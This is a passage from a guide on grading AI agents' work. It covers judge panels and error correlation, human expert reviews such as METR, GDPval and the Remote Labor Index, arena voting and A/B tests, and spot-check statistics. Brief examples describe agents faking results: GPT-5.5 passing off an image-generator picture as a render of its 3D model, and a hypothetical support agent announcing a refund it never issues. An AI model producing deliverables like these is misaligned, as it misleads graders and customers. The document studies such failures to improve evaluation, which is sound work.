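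Judges may make more varied errors when they grade agents' work. On the rubric criteria that Peng and colleagues tested, three of the strongest judges shared on average only 16.1% of their errors on research reports and 20.6% on coding transcripts. If these figures are the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, two independent judges that each erred on 10% of items would share about 5%. At that error rate, an overlap of 20.6% would imply a correlation of roughly 0.27, and three judges with that correlation would be about as useful as two independent ones.

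Wang and colleagues also found that two judge models partly overlapped in the trials they got wrong. They tested five judging methods with GPT-5-mini and with a Qwen model, and counted the trials that at least four of the five methods got wrong. There were 48 such trials with GPT-5-mini and 78 with Qwen. The two sets shared 22 trials, compared with about four expected by chance. The errors in GPT-5-mini's 48 trials were mostly false fails, often because it relied on the last screenshot and missed an earlier success. Those in Qwen's 78 were nearly all false passes, typically of incomplete work or of results that broke a condition such as "nearest".

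Peng and colleagues removed criteria that nobody could settle, whereas Kohli kept ambiguous items, so clear and specific questions may partly explain the lower overlap. The tasks and models also differ, and no published figure for r can safely replace measuring it on one's own trials.

### Majority, unanimity and averages

The voting rule sets the balance between false passes and false fails. Suppose each of three independent judges wrongly passes 20% of failed trials and wrongly fails 10% of successful ones.

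| Rule | Failed trials passed | Successful trials failed |
|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Majority must pass | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three must pass | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| One pass is enough | 48.8% | 0.1% |

Only the majority rule reduces both false passes and false failures. Requiring all three judges to agree on a pass suits a check on something dangerous, such as whether an agent stayed within its permissions, where a false pass is much worse than a second look. Accepting a pass from any one judge makes sense when the evaluator wants a short list of near-certain failures to study.

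Correlated errors weaken all these effects but leave their direction unchanged. Wang and colleagues report precision and recall for a vote among six judging methods, all running on GPT-5-mini. Applied to their 492 successful and 439 failed trials, those rates imply roughly these counts:

| Rule | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 62 | 24 |
| At least three of six pass | 51 | 33 |
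| At least five of six pass | 17 | 160 |

Raising the number of votes needed to pass from three to five removed 34 false passes but added 127 false fails. With three votes, the panel was right on about 91.0% of trials, compared with 90.8% for the best single method.

An evaluator can combine scores on a scale by taking the mean or the median. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.63 and a median of 0.9. The median is better if the 0.1 came from a judge that misread the transcript, and worse if that judge was the only one to notice a false claim. Neither removes a bias that all the judges share. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the average is the share of judges that passed the trial. It is useful for sorting trials by how much the judges disagree, but a value of 0.67 does not mean that the trial has a 67% chance of having succeeded.

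### SLR-Eval's nine verdicts

*SLR-Eval* (2026) uses three models to grade agents that review early design proposals for software such as Linux and Kubernetes. The rubric lists the problems that the projects' own experts raised and the changes they agreed on. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each grade every criterion three times, giving 1 if the agent's review satisfies the criterion, −1 if it contradicts the experts' position and 0 otherwise. The grade for each criterion is the median of the nine scores.

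The 23 agents and 1,726 criteria gave 39,698 pairs of a response and a criterion, and each pair received nine verdicts. Two verdicts on whether a response satisfied a criterion agreed 94.1% of the time on average, and all nine agreed for 85.8% of the response-criterion pairs. The paper warns that this agreement does not establish accuracy, because separate runs of a model can make the same errors.

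To test accuracy, two people independently graded 852 of the pairs. They agreed with each other on 89.6%.

| Grader | Agreement with reviewer 1 | Agreement with reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict, on average | 91.3% | 88.5% |
| Majority of nine | 92.4% | 89.7% |
| The other reviewer | 89.6% | 89.6% |

A single verdict agreed with a reviewer's 89.9% of the time on average, about as often as the reviewers agreed with each other. Adding eight more verdicts raised agreement by just over one percentage point.

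The remaining errors explain why the gain was so small. On the 763 pairs where the reviewers agreed, the panel matched them 95.8% of the time, and in all 32 mismatches it withheld credit that both people had given. Random errors would have gone in both directions, so the panel was too strict by the reviewers' standard. The judges' prompt may be partly responsible, since it gives no credit for partial coverage and forbids inferring anything the agent did not write. More verdicts under the same prompt would repeat the strictness. Changing the prompt might help. Passing a criterion on four votes instead of five might also help, if the wrongly failed criteria had some votes in their favour.

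Replacing the median with the mean barely changed the order of the 23 agents (the rank correlation was 0.997).

### Sending disagreements to a person

A panel of judges may be better at finding doubtful cases than at deciding them. *AURA-Eval* cuts an agent's transcript just before a risky decision, has a model continue it, and asks judges whether the model noticed the risk, how it responded and whether its action was safe. Shang and colleagues compared five judges with human labels on 243 samples. Excluding ties, the panel's most common verdict matched the human label on 76.5% of samples. When all five judges agreed, their verdict matched it on 97.7%. The team deliberately included many samples on which the judges disagreed, so the 76.5% understates how often the panel would match human labels on ordinary samples.

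The five judges produced no leading verdict on 17 samples, and a cheaper panel of three produced none on 10. The three-judge panel's accuracy of 74.7% excludes those 10. Over all 243 samples, the panel matched the human label 71.6% of the time, compared with 74.1% for the best single judge. A panel's accuracy should therefore always be reported with the number of cases it left undecided.

The evaluator can accept unanimous verdicts and have a person decide the rest. With the three independent judges from the earlier table, 0.8% of failed trials would still pass and 0.1% of successful ones would still fail, assuming the person is always right. The person would read 48% of the failed trials and 27% of the successful ones.

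Real judges agree on wrong answers more often than independent judges would. In Kohli's main test, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those (9.1%), whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The majority was right on only 63.1% of the 681 split items, so disagreement was a good warning, but a person would have had to label about two-thirds of the set to review them all. The workload depends heavily on the task. Reviewing every split verdict in *SLR-Eval* would have required reading about 14% of the pairs, or some 5,600.

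Kohli also found that the judges disagreed with each other more often on items where people disagreed. One person's grade is least reliable on these items, so it is worth having two people grade at least some of them.

A single judge can also trigger escalation. *Trust or Escalate* (2025), by Jung and colleagues, uses one model's confidence in its verdict to decide when to pass a case on. This avoids running a panel but misses errors the judge is confident about.

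### What to pay for first

Better evidence for one judge often buys more than extra judges. Wang and colleagues report token costs that allow a direct comparison, all with GPT-5-mini:

| Set-up | Tokens per trial | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, last screenshot only | about 1,000 | 83.8% |
| One judge, up to 48 screenshots | 3,500 | 90.8% |
| Six methods, at least three must pass | more than 44,000 | about 91.0% |

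The extra screenshots added 7.0 points and used 2,500 tokens, while the other five methods added about 0.2 points and used more than 40,000. A panel of different models might have done better, because all six methods used the same model. Accuracy fell to 86.7% when the team replaced the 48 screenshots with 192 smaller ones that had the same total number of pixels.

Replacing the judge model can also help more than adding another. With the same 48-screenshot method, accuracy was 85.7% with the Qwen model and 90.9% with Gemini 3 Flash. But an evaluator needs human labels to know which judge is best, whether it is too strict and how far two judges' errors overlap. The first few hundred labels are therefore more useful than a second judge. In Kohli's data, the estimate of the effective number settled after about 200 items.

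Once the first judge has good evidence and a known error rate, a second judge can make further human review much more productive. Suppose two judges are each right on 90% of 1,000 trials, with an error correlation of 0.3. They are both wrong on 37 trials and disagree on 126. A person who reviews those 126 will find 63 of the first judge's 100 errors, but would find only about 13 by reviewing 126 trials chosen at random. At the three cents per verdict that Im paid for GPT-5.6 Sol, the second judge costs $30.

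At a correlation of 0.8, the judges disagree on only 36 trials, and reviewing those uncovers 18 errors. The other 82 errors are in trials where both judges agree, so a person can find them only by checking some of those trials too.

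## Expert reviewers, crowds and user tests

Evaluators usually check grading programs and model judges against human grades. Anthropic's table lists "gold-standard quality" as a strength of human graders, but people overlook things, apply different standards and are influenced by polished presentation. Anyone who relies on human grades should know how often a second person, or the same person on another day, would grade the same work differently.

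### Setting up an expert review

Good reviewers accept or reject the same kind of work in their own jobs. For the kettle shop's disputed refunds, that means support managers rather than the engineers who built the agent. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built a test of office work in 44 occupations with professionals who had at least four years' experience, and 14 on average. Participants had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. The quiz is worth copying even in a small review, because it identifies reviewers who misread the criteria before any of their grades are counted.

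An employer can also apply its own hiring standard. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave agents tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two models averaged 65% on the rubric. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, and none met the standard for an employee. Work can earn most of the points on a rubric and still be unusable, so a review form should include a separate question about whether the reviewer would accept the work.

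For the shop's managers, the form could look like this:

```
CASE 31   Read the conversation, the agent's actions and the policy.

1. Was the refund decision right?       yes / no / policy does not say
2. Which clause or fact decided it?     ____
3. Would you send this reply as it is?  yes / no
4. If not, what is the main fault?      facts / tone / missing step / other
```

Two managers fill it in separately. If they talk first, the more senior or more confident one may decide both grades, and their agreement will look better than it is. When they disagree on question 1, their answers to question 2 usually show why. One of them may have missed a fact, which is easy to correct. If the policy doesn't cover the case, the shop has to make a rule, add it to the criteria and regrade earlier cases. A third manager decides any disagreements that remain. The evaluator should keep the original answers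 and calculate agreement from those, since discussion removes the disagreements that show which criteria are unclear.

Reviewers should not know which agent produced the work, or whether an agent produced it at all. This is hard to achieve completely. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left the style alone, and some deliverables were still identifiable. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Asking reviewers to guess the source after they have graded shows how well the blinding worked.

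Reviewers also need enough time to examine the whole product. For *GAMEGO* (2026), six hired experts compared video games that agents had built. They played every game to the end before choosing, which let them judge more than the artwork on the title screen.

Finally, the pile should include work by people, so that the agent's score can be compared with theirs. Suppose the managers would send 72 of 100 replies by the agent and 80 of 100 by the shop's own staff. The agent is only 8 points behind, and with samples this small the gap could be chance.

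### METR's study of code maintainers

The research organisation METR used a baseline of this kind in a March 2026 study of whether code that passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified is good enough for a project to adopt. It recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that agents had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

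METR uploaded the patches to private copies of the projects and did not tell the maintainers who had written them. The maintainers reviewed the patches in batches that never contained the same issue twice. They reviewed as they normally would, except that they didn't have the project's automatic checks and they ignored missing tests, which the agents hadn't been asked to write. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason, and estimated how close the patch was to being acceptable. METR checked whether the maintainers became harsher after seeing an issue several times and found no sign of it.

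Among the patches were 47 that human developers had written and the projects had actually merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate was 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automated test scores, and METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points, so nearly a third of it came from strictness that the maintainers also applied to human work.

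The maintainers often objected to poor code quality, such as verbose code or a disregard for the project's conventions. But they also found patches that passed every test yet broke other code or did not fix the reported bug. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, those differences may reflect the reviewers as much as the projects.

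For its main figures, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found one issue where a valid patch had failed the tests. That is fewer than Aggarwal and Hu's work on strict tests would suggest, but the sample was small and not random.

METR lists several limits to its study. It used one benchmark with one software wrapper, the issues were old, and a maintainer might have recognised a patch that the project had merged. The newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so current models may do better. The agents also had only one attempt, while a human developer would revise after reading the maintainer's comments, so METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of producing acceptable code. It expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. METR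 also found what it considers weak evidence that acceptance rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

### What a 68% baseline measures

All 47 human patches had once been good enough to merge. The maintainers may have rejected some because standards had risen, because they would have written the code differently, or because they made a mistake. Most of the objections were probably minor, since the maintainers rated the average human patch 90% of the way to acceptable. Separating random disagreement from changed standards would require two maintainers to review the same patch, but only one reviewed each patch in METR's main analysis.

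The baseline is uncertain because it comes from 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would have an adjusted rate between 42% and 62%. METR's error bars do not include this uncertainty.

Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that reviewers never accept a bad patch. Suppose they accept 68% of good patches and 10% of bad ones. If q is the share of an agent's patches that are good, then

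observed rate = 0.68 × q + 0.10 × (1 − q),

and an observed rate of 34% gives q = (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or about 41% instead of 50%. An evaluator can measure the 10% by planting patches with known faults.

For these reasons, a human grade can be called a "gold standard" only if its errors have also been measured. Without the 47 human patches, METR would have reported a gap of 35 points and could not have known that it was too large.

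### GDPval

GDPval, which OpenAI published in October 2025, compares agents' work with a professional's. It has 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI released 220. The tasks require finished products, such as spreadsheets, slide decks and legal memos, that would take a professional about seven hours on average. An expert in the same occupation receives the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranks the deliverables and writes a justification.

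Expert grading takes a lot of time. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on every released task and had three experts grade each result, for 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average. Grading each model therefore took roughly 2,000 hours of expert time, or less where an expert ranked several models' work together.

To measure agreement, the researchers scored each verdict as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the expert preferred the human's. The agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a win and a tie have an agreement of 0.5. Agreement between experts averaged 70.8%, compared with the 50% expected if each had picked a winner by tossing a coin.

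OpenAI also built an automated grader on GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, about five points less often than the experts agreed with one another. The experts' agreement was only about 21 points above chance, so the gap is about a quarter of that margin. Agreement was lower on work by OpenAI's strongest models, possibly because the grader was biased towards models from its own family. The grader could not run software in languages other than Python, browse the web or reliably interpret sounds other than speech. The researchers excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because of such limits, and they still recommend using human experts.

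The justifications are useful for improving an agent. Experts most often rejected work by Claude, Gemini and Grok because it did not follow the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. When the researchers told GPT-5 to inspect its files as images and correct the layout, its win rate rose by five points. Such corrections matter to a client, who would reject a PDF covered in black squares, a fault that had affected over half of GPT-5's PDFs. But formatting can also sway a grader who has not checked the figures, so the higher win rate may overstate the improvement. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that little is known about how the experts were encouraged to judge as a paying customer would.

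Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5. The natural reference point is below 100%, because a second professional as skilled as the first would win as often as lose, and so would win or tie at least half the time.

The gap between two models also depends on how ties are counted. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% and tied 14%, while GPT-5.2 at its highest effort won 50% and tied 21%. The two are 3 points apart, at 74% and 71%, if a tie counts as a success, and 6.5 points apart if it counts as half a success.

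### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, such as product animations, floor plans and web games. The projects took the freelancers 29 hours on average. For each project, an agent receives the client's brief and files and produces its own version.

The team first tried a detailed rubric for each project and gave it up, because work could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. Evaluators now read the brief, examine the freelancer's deliverable and the agent's, and answer as a reasonable client would:

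1. The agent's work does not satisfy the brief as well, or is much worse, and the client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well, and the client would accept it.
3. It meets that standard and is better overall.

Three evaluators grade each project independently and write down their reasons, and the majority decides. The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects that receive a 2 or a 3. At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%.

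Evaluators agreed on 94.4% of these verdicts. But two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time, so this figure is almost no evidence that they can tell good work from bad. Agreement was more informative when evaluators in the same study chose the better of two agents' deliverables, with ties allowed. They agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. They picked opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases, so most disagreements were between a winner and a tie.

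An evaluation took 11 minutes on average, which is short for work that took days. But many failures were obvious, such as corrupted files (18% of deliverables) and incomplete work (36%). Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as agents improved, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

Unlike METR, the team did not hide human work among the agents' deliverables. Evaluators use the freelancer's version as the reference, so nobody knows how often they would accept a second freelancer's version of the same project. That rate would show how high a score to expect from a good agent.

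By mid-2026 the best automation rate had reached 15.8%, with Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The organisation also tried to replace its human evaluators with an agent that opened the deliverables in real applications. It adjusted the judge's threshold until its acceptance rate on four older models matched the human rate, then applied it to two newer models:

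| Agent's model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models, used for tuning | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but accepted two to three times as much of the new work as it should have. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture made from it. The 3D model was crude, and GPT-5.5 had made the picture with an image generator instead. A judge can discover this only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the geometry. The judge had been tuned on work from older agents, which probably included fewer convincing fakes, and this left it too lenient.

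In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for that model at high effort, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The page refers readers to a separate system card for details of the evaluation. Scores have risen from 2.5% partly because the agents now work under better conditions. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety gave them up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their drafts.

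At a score near 41%, random verdicts would agree only about half the time. The agreement rate from 2025 therefore isn't evidence that the new scores are reliable, and the evaluators' agreement would have to be measured again on this harder mixture of good and bad work.

### Paid raters and public votes

Experts are too slow and expensive for many comparisons, so an evaluator can instead hire raters without special training through a crowdsourcing service or let the public vote.

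Paid raters are suited to questions that a careful stranger can answer from the material provided, such as which of two refund explanations is clearer. They can't be expected to know whether a tax return is correct. Many are paid by the item, which gives them a reason to hurry, and some may use a model to answer. Evaluators usually include a few questions with known answers and discard the work of raters who get them wrong. This catches inattentive raters but not a misunderstanding that raters share, so the instructions need a trial run, just as an expert's criteria do.

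Other evaluations rely on visitors to public sites. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, a visitor types a request, reads replies from two unnamed models and picks the one they prefer. Visitors have no obligation to the site, and they bring their own questions, which makes the mix more varied than in a fixed test.

*RSI Arena* (2026) shows how much filtering such votes can need. The arena ran for four days at a machine-learning conference and online. The organisers counted a vote only if the visitor had enough time to read both answers, ignored browsers whose votes mostly failed this check, and removed other noisy votes. This left 1,291 of 1,685 votes. In a later round, a larger share of votes passed (1,319 of 1,444), and voters answered 161 of 167 attention checks correctly. A vote that passes such filters can still be careless, since time on a page does not show what someone read.

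### How votes become a ranking

A simple win rate is unfair if some agents face harder opponents. Most arenas instead use the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each agent a strength r. The probability that agent i beats agent j is

P(i beats j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)).

A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. If s = exp(r), the probability that i beats j is sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

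Suppose voters compare three support agents. A beats B in 20 of 30 votes, and B beats C in 20 of 30. Nobody has compared A with C. Strengths of s = 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit these votes exactly, since 4 / (4 + 2) and 2 / (2 + 1) are both two-thirds. The same formula gives A a 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%, chance of beating C.

Arenas often publish strengths on the Elo scale from chess, where a gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. The gap between agents i and j is therefore 400 × log₁₀(sᵢ / sⱼ). A is 120 points above B and 241 above C.

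The prediction for A and C can be wrong. Suppose 30 people now compare them and split 15 to 15. No set of strengths fits all three results. The best compromise puts A 39 points above B and B 39 above C, which predicts that A beats B 56% of the time and C 61% of the time. The actual figures were 67% and 50%. C might be the better agent for angry customers and A for everyone else. A single ranking hides such differences, so the results for each pair and type of task are worth publishing as well.

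*CoArena* (2026) explains that the model has a solution only if a chain of wins and a chain of losses connect every agent to every other. An agent that has never lost, for example, would get an infinite strength.

Close contests need many votes. Distinguishing a 52% win rate from an even match takes about 2,400 votes if they are all independent. Votes often aren't independent, because one person may cast dozens. If six reviewers in *GAMEGO* all judged the same 124 pairs of games, they would supply 744 judgements, but on only 124 pairs. *CoArena* therefore groups related votes when it calculates its error margins. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image generators, mentions an arena that requires 10,000 comparisons before it reports a model's score, and describes arenas as too slow for testing changes during development.

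A ranking shows which models did better than others, but not whether their answers were good. In *RSI Arena*, 129 of the 1,291 valid votes, or a tenth, were for "both are bad". Leaving those votes out would not change the order of the models, but it would hide how often visitors rejected both answers.

### What voters reward, and who takes part

Voters see the answer but rarely check what it is based on. On *Search Arena* (2025), where people compare models that search the web, answers with more citations won more often. The coefficient was 0.209, so a one-unit advantage on the study's citation measure raises the chance of winning from 50% to 55%. Voters favoured extra citations even when the cited page did not support the claim.

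Answers with many citations may also be better in other ways, so the coefficient alone does not prove that the citations caused people to vote for them. The result for unsupporting citations is harder to explain by differences in quality. An evaluator could find out whether citations themselves affect votes by adding irrelevant ones to some answers and leaving the other answers unchanged.

The problem is likely to be worse with agents, because voters see less of the work. If one support agent warmly announces a refund but never issues it, and another issues the refund with a curt message, a voter who reads only the messages will probably prefer the first. Showing voters the refunds table would help, as it did with model judges. Arenas can also adjust for the problem after the votes are in. In July 2026, Arena, as the company behind Chatbot Arena is now called, added a leaderboard that accounts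 for factual accuracy as well as votes.

The voters are also self-selected. Many voters in *RSI Arena* were visitors to a research conference, whose questions and tastes may differ from those of a shop's customers. A company can deal with this by inviting a sample of its own customers to vote on the kinds of request they make.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they chose. Meta tested 27 versions privately before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each have a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average, by chance. The paper also found that companies with more models on the site received more of its data, and that training on even limited additional data could raise results on a related test by up to a relative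 112%.

The site's operators disputed the paper, saying that it contained errors, that every developer was welcome to submit more models for testing, and that one developer's decision to submit more did not make the site unfair to another. This answers the charge of favouritism better than the statistical one, because choosing the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result even if every developer may do it. Publishing only votes collected after release would remove the inflation due to luck, but a developer would still benefit from having picked the version that voters find most appealing.

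*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how models perform in long, consequential tasks. The evidence supports the weaker claim that appearance affects votes. Persuasive answers are often also good, and the newer arenas do use long tasks.

### Arenas for agents

In these arenas, voters compare finished work. In *Computer Agent Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a platform where two agents operate cloud computers and a person compares them. *CoArena* does the same for computer-use agents and teams of agents, with tasks its users submit.

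*DSArena* (2026) compares data-science agents. Users upload their own data, describe the analysis they need and vote between two complete reports without knowing which model wrote which. They can judge better than a stranger whether a report answers their question, though they may not notice a wrong statistical test. The researchers also recorded reasons for the votes, which help developers find out whether an agent lost because of its charts or its conclusions. They then compared people's choices with those of model judges. All the agents use the same software and tools, so the comparison is mostly between models.

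Pairwise votes on agents are slow to collect because a user has to wait for two analyses before casting one vote. Arena doesn't use pairwise votes for its Agent Arena leaderboard. It observes people using agents for their own work and estimates how much each model contributes. Its method, which it calls causal tracing, treats an agent as a system of several components. The signals include whether tools work reliably, whether the agent completes the task and how well it responds to direction. By August 13, 2026, Arena had data from 1,793,983 sessions with 49 models. Claude Opus 5 led with a "net improvement" of 12.19% at $1.78 per task, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 10.86% at $1.38.

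Signals from real sessions are harder to influence with a charming message, and users provide them without stopping to vote. But they are indirect, since a user who stops correcting an agent may be satisfied or may have given up.

### A/B tests

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns each user to one of two versions of an agent and compares outcomes such as how many users return, complete a purchase or ask for a human. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the agent version.

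Suppose the kettle shop gives 10,000 customers the old support agent and 10,000 a new one. Within a week, 12.0% of the first group and 11.0% of the second contact the shop again. The difference is 1.0 percentage point, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 points, so the new agent probably reduced repeat contacts. The shop should assign each customer, rather than each conversation, to one of the agents. Otherwise, someone who writes twice may get both, which would make the comparison less clear.

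Repeat contacts may have dropped because the new agent solved more problems, granted refunds that the policy forbids, or was so unhelpful that people stopped asking. Measuring refunds and complaints as well would narrow down the possibilities, and so would reading transcripts from both groups. If the new version changed the model, the prompt and the refund tool together, the test can't show which change mattered.

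Rare harms are also difficult to detect. Suppose the old agent sends one customer in 5,000 somebody else's order details, and the new one does so twice as often. If each agent serves 10,000 customers, the expected counts are two and four, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. All six breaches would also affect real customers. Checks for such failures belong in a test environment, where an evaluator can stage the dangerous request hundreds of times.

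Anthropic's guide adds that an A/B test can take days or weeks, needs enough traffic, and covers only changes that a company deploys. It suits a version that has already passed the quicker tests, and the company can also use it to check those tests. If the version that scored higher on the judge's rubric leads to more repeat contacts and complaints, the rubric may reward something customers don't want. A sample of conversations that the judge passed but customers complained about is a good place to look for it.

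## Spot-checking automated grades against human labels

In a spot check, people grade a small sample of the trials that a program or a model judge has already graded. Comparing the two sets of grades shows how often the automated grader makes each kind of mistake. An evaluator can then use those error rates to estimate the true pass rate of all the trials. One or two hundred human grades, or *labels*, are often enough if the evaluator chose the sample properly and the judge isn't too weak.

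### Steps of a spot check

Suppose a judge has graded 1,000 trials by the kettle shop's support agent.

1. Draw the sample with random numbers, from the same agent and tasks that the grades will describe. If the agent attempted each task several times, spread the sample over as many tasks as possible.
2. Hide the judge's verdict and its reasons, because a reviewer who sees "pass" may look for grounds to agree. Check that the reviewers have all the evidence. The software that prepared trials for Im's annotators at first cut some of it off, and Im fixed this before labelling began.
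3. Have people label the trials independently, as in an expert review, with two people on at least some of them.
4. Count false passes and false fails separately.
5. Read every disagreement and fix its cause, such as a vague criterion or missing tool results. Sometimes the label is wrong. Anyone who corrects labels should also recheck some trials where the person and the judge agreed, or the corrections can only make the judge look better.
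6. Test the revised judge on trials that played no part in the revision.

Testing a judge on the same labels used to tune its prompt makes the judge look better than it is. If a developer rewrites the prompt until the judge correctly grades nine trials it had gotten wrong, the perfect score on those nine is no evidence of how well it will grade the next thousand. The simplest safeguard is to set aside half of the labels at the start and not use them until the prompt is final.

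*When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) shows why the fourth step matters. It reports a spot check of 50 answers graded by GPT-4.1-mini:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | 6 | 1 |
| **Judge: incorrect** | 1 | 42 |

The judge agreed with the human labels on 96% of answers, with a kappa of 0.83. But people considered only seven of the answers correct. The judge passed six of those seven, which is compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from 42% to almost 100%. The evidence on incorrect answers is much firmer, since the judge rejected 42 of 43. A developer could trust this judge to reject bad answers, but would know little about how well it grades an agent that is usually right.

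### Random, stratified and targeted samples

| Sample | How to draw it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Every trial has the same chance of selection | Estimates for all trials, but with few examples of anything rare |
| Stratified | Random selection within groups, such as the judge's passes and its fails | Estimates for each group, and for all trials after weighting each group by its size |
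| Targeted | Trials that look suspicious, such as those with a customer complaint or a split between judges | Finding faults, but no estimate of how common they are |

A targeted sample gives badly wrong error rates when treated as a random one. In the earlier example, two judges were each right on 90% of 1,000 trials. They disagreed on 126 trials, and the first judge was wrong on 63 of those. An evaluator who treated the disagreements as a random sample would conclude that this judge is wrong half the time, instead of 10% of the time.

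Adding a random sample of the remaining trials fixes this by making the suspicious trials one group in a stratified sample. Suppose the evaluator reads all 126 disagreements and finds 63 errors, then reads 100 of the other 874 trials and finds four. The estimate is 63 + 874 × 4/100, or about 98 errors in 1,000 trials, close to the true 100.

Im's 120 labelled trials were a stratified sample too, with groups that depended partly on which graders disagreed.

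### How many trials to check

If a fault affects a share f of trials, the probability that n random checks all miss it is (1 − f)ⁿ. When 60 checks find no errors, the largest error rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

So a clean sample of 60 leaves an upper bound of about 5%, at 95% confidence. A quick approximation is 3/n.

The same formula gives the number of transcripts needed to find a rare fault. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a fault that affects 1% of trials, n must satisfy 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which takes 299 transcripts. A fault that affects 5% of trials takes 59 transcripts, and one that affects 0.1% takes 2,995, so a targeted search is the only practical way to find very rare faults.

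Only the failed trials in a sample show how often the judge wrongly passes failures, so the sample size that matters is often smaller than the number of trials checked. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, a random sample of 60 trials contains about six failures. Even if the judge correctly failed all six, it could still be passing as many as 39% of failures overall.

Repeated trials of the same task also provide less evidence than independent ones, because a judge that misreads one trial will probably misread the next. The formula for the effective number of judges applies here too. If the 60 checks are six trials of each of ten tasks, and errors within a task have a correlation of 0.5, each set of six is equivalent to 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent trials. The whole sample is equivalent to about 17, so finding no errors in it leaves an upper bound of roughly 16% on the judge's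 error rate.

### From checked grades to a true pass rate

Suppose the shop's judge passed 900 trials and failed 100. People check 60 from each group and find six false passes and three false fails.

| Judge's verdict | Trials | Checked | Good in fact | Estimated good trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 900 | 60 | 54 | 900 × 54/60 = 810 |
| Fail | 100 | 60 | 3 | 100 × 3/60 = 5 |

The estimated true pass rate is 815 in 1,000, or 81.5%, compared with the judge's 90%. Its 95% margin of error is

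1.96 × √(0.9² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 60 + 0.1² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 60) ≈ 0.07,

so the true rate is probably between about 75% and 88%. In each term, the squared number is the group's share of all trials, and the next two are the shares of checked trials that were good and bad.

Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the passed trials, because there are nine times as many of them as failed trials. Checking 108 passes and 12 fails would take the same work and reduce the margin to about 5 points. But 12 fails are too few to learn much about false fails, so an equal split is better for someone who wants to fix the judge.

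### The correction formula

An evaluator who already knows a judge's error rates can correct its pass rate directly. Let p be the true pass rate, a the share of good trials that the judge passes, and b the share of bad trials that it fails. Like the acceptance rate of METR's maintainers, the judge's pass rate q can include bad work as well as good:

q = a × p + (1 − b) × (1 − p).

Multiplying out gives q = (a + b − 1) × p + 1 − b, and solving for p gives

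p = (q + b − 1) / (a + b − 1).

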